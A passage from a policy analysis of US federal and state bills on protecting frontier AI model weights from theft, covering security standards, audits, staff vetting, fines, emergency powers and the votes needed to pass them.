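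Congress could define the required level of security by the kind of attacker a lab must be able to withstand. For example, the statute could require protection against "most routine operations by the most capable foreign intelligence services", which is roughly SL4, and leave the technical details to an agency. This would follow the results-based approach TSA adopted in 2022 and avoid writing today's security products into law. SL5 would need a later deadline, or perhaps a trial at one site first.

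#### Inspection and breach reports

The reporting duty is the strongest part of the bill. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to its weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even without proof that anyone had copied them.

A large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check its defences. A very large one would also hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The auditors would have access to systems, records and staff. They could not have a financial stake in the lab, and the lab could not make their fee depend on the result. But the company would still choose its own examiner, and examiners who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient.

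Private auditors may be good at finding ordinary weaknesses, but they are less likely to know which methods foreign intelligence services have used recently. A statute on securing model weights should therefore add government inspectors with security clearances, who would visit on a neutral schedule that a judge would accept as grounds for a warrant.

#### Staff vetting

Neither the bill's weight-security provision nor the sponsors' summary mentions vetting staff. This is the biggest gap, since bribing an engineer may be cheaper than breaking into a network. The chemical programme offers a model that doesn't require security clearances. The lab would send the government the names of people who can open or copy the weights, and officials would check them against intelligence records within a fixed time.

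Checks on individuals would let a lab keep most of its foreign researchers, whereas a nationality rule would exclude people who pose no danger. But the checks would miss some spies with clean records. The statute would need to give people who failed a check a way to appeal, and say whether the lab could move them to other work during the appeal without breaking employment law. It should also limit the number of people with access, so that fewer need vetting.

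#### Penalties

The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, or up to $365 million a year for one continuing violation. The lab with $50 billion in revenue could pay that fine for more than five years before the total reached the $2 billion cost of the security upgrade in the earlier illustration. It might therefore have a financial reason to pay the fine rather than comply.

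The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which the lab could not treat as a cost of doing business. Even so, fines would work better across companies of very different sizes if they were set as a share of revenue.

#### Emergency power and review

The bill gives the Commerce Secretary a stronger emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, after which the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The developer could get a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, followed by review in the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

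This power could be used to protect weights indirectly. Suppose intelligence officers learned that a foreign service was inside a lab's network and about to copy a model that could help make a biological weapon. The Secretary could restrict the model's use and require better security before lifting the restriction. This would be harder to do for a model that was valuable but not dangerous in this way, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A rival state's use of a stolen model to speed up its own research would not meet that definition.

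The emergency power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A lab that received another letter like Anthropic's could cite this provision, and Commerce would reply that it was acting because of the danger of foreign military use, which is a different ground. Congress should specify whether the provision bars Commerce from restricting a model on that ground.

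A law aimed at theft could instead borrow from the pipeline statute and allow a security directive that expires after 90 days unless a board of officials from several agencies approves it. Requiring several agencies to agree would make it harder for one official to punish or favour a company.

#### Funding

The bill would charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of a registration scheme. Inspectors who understand training clusters are expensive, and the labs can pay them more than the government can. Congress would have to fund inspectors every year or let the agency charge higher fees.

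The government can reasonably make a rich lab pay for ordinary security. The case for public money is stronger at SL5, because much of the benefit goes to the country. Without help, a lab might respond to the standard by training less capable models or moving some of its work abroad.

### What California and New York already require

Two states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Among other topics, the framework must cover how they use cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

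A lab could argue that "unreleased" describes the model, so the duty ends once customers can use it. The more natural reading covers any weights the company has not published. The FRONTIER Act avoids this ambiguity by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab that published a modest plan and followed it would comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should instead let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

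California's reporting rule also doesn't cover the kind of theft that matters most here. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model to use for research.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The legislature first passed a stricter bill, which ARI praised for demanding reasonable cybersecurity protections. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers replaced it with one much closer to California's law. The final law drops outside audits and lowers the fines, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (MultiState's *New York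 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect weights | Follow a published plan that meets federal minimum requirements | Follow a published plan | Follow a published plan |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest firms | None required by 2026 | None in the final law |
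| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither state requires SL4 or anything like it, and neither could easily check whether a lab met such a standard. State officials generally cannot see intelligence about who is attacking the labs.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she published a summary of that version on 19 November without the bill text, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the start of December.

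### Other bills, and the votes they would need

Several other proposals touch on weights, though none would secure them.

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to report the theft of weights to Commerce (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).
- The AI Cyber Defense Act of 22 October would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.
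- Gottheimer's American AI Security Act of 10 November would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. A thief could have taken the weights months earlier, during training.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers systems that companies offer to others, so a model still inside the lab would fall outside it.

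The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's auditors to examine how well labs protect their weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The FRONTIER Act instead requires them to study the market for verification organisations. Restoring the audit would be a modest first step, since Congress could learn how bad the problem is before deciding what to require.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and audits before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists, according to Crowell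 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The midterm elections improved their prospects, because Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. An ordinary Senate bill still needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto, assuming everyone voted and no Democrat defected.

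National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates and that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. It expects bills to do best if they have support from both parties or are attached to legislation that Congress has to pass. A short clause on weight security might meet both conditions. It could go into the annual defence bill or the renewal of the Defense Production Act, and Republicans can more easily support protecting American technology from Chinese spies than regulating what American companies may release.
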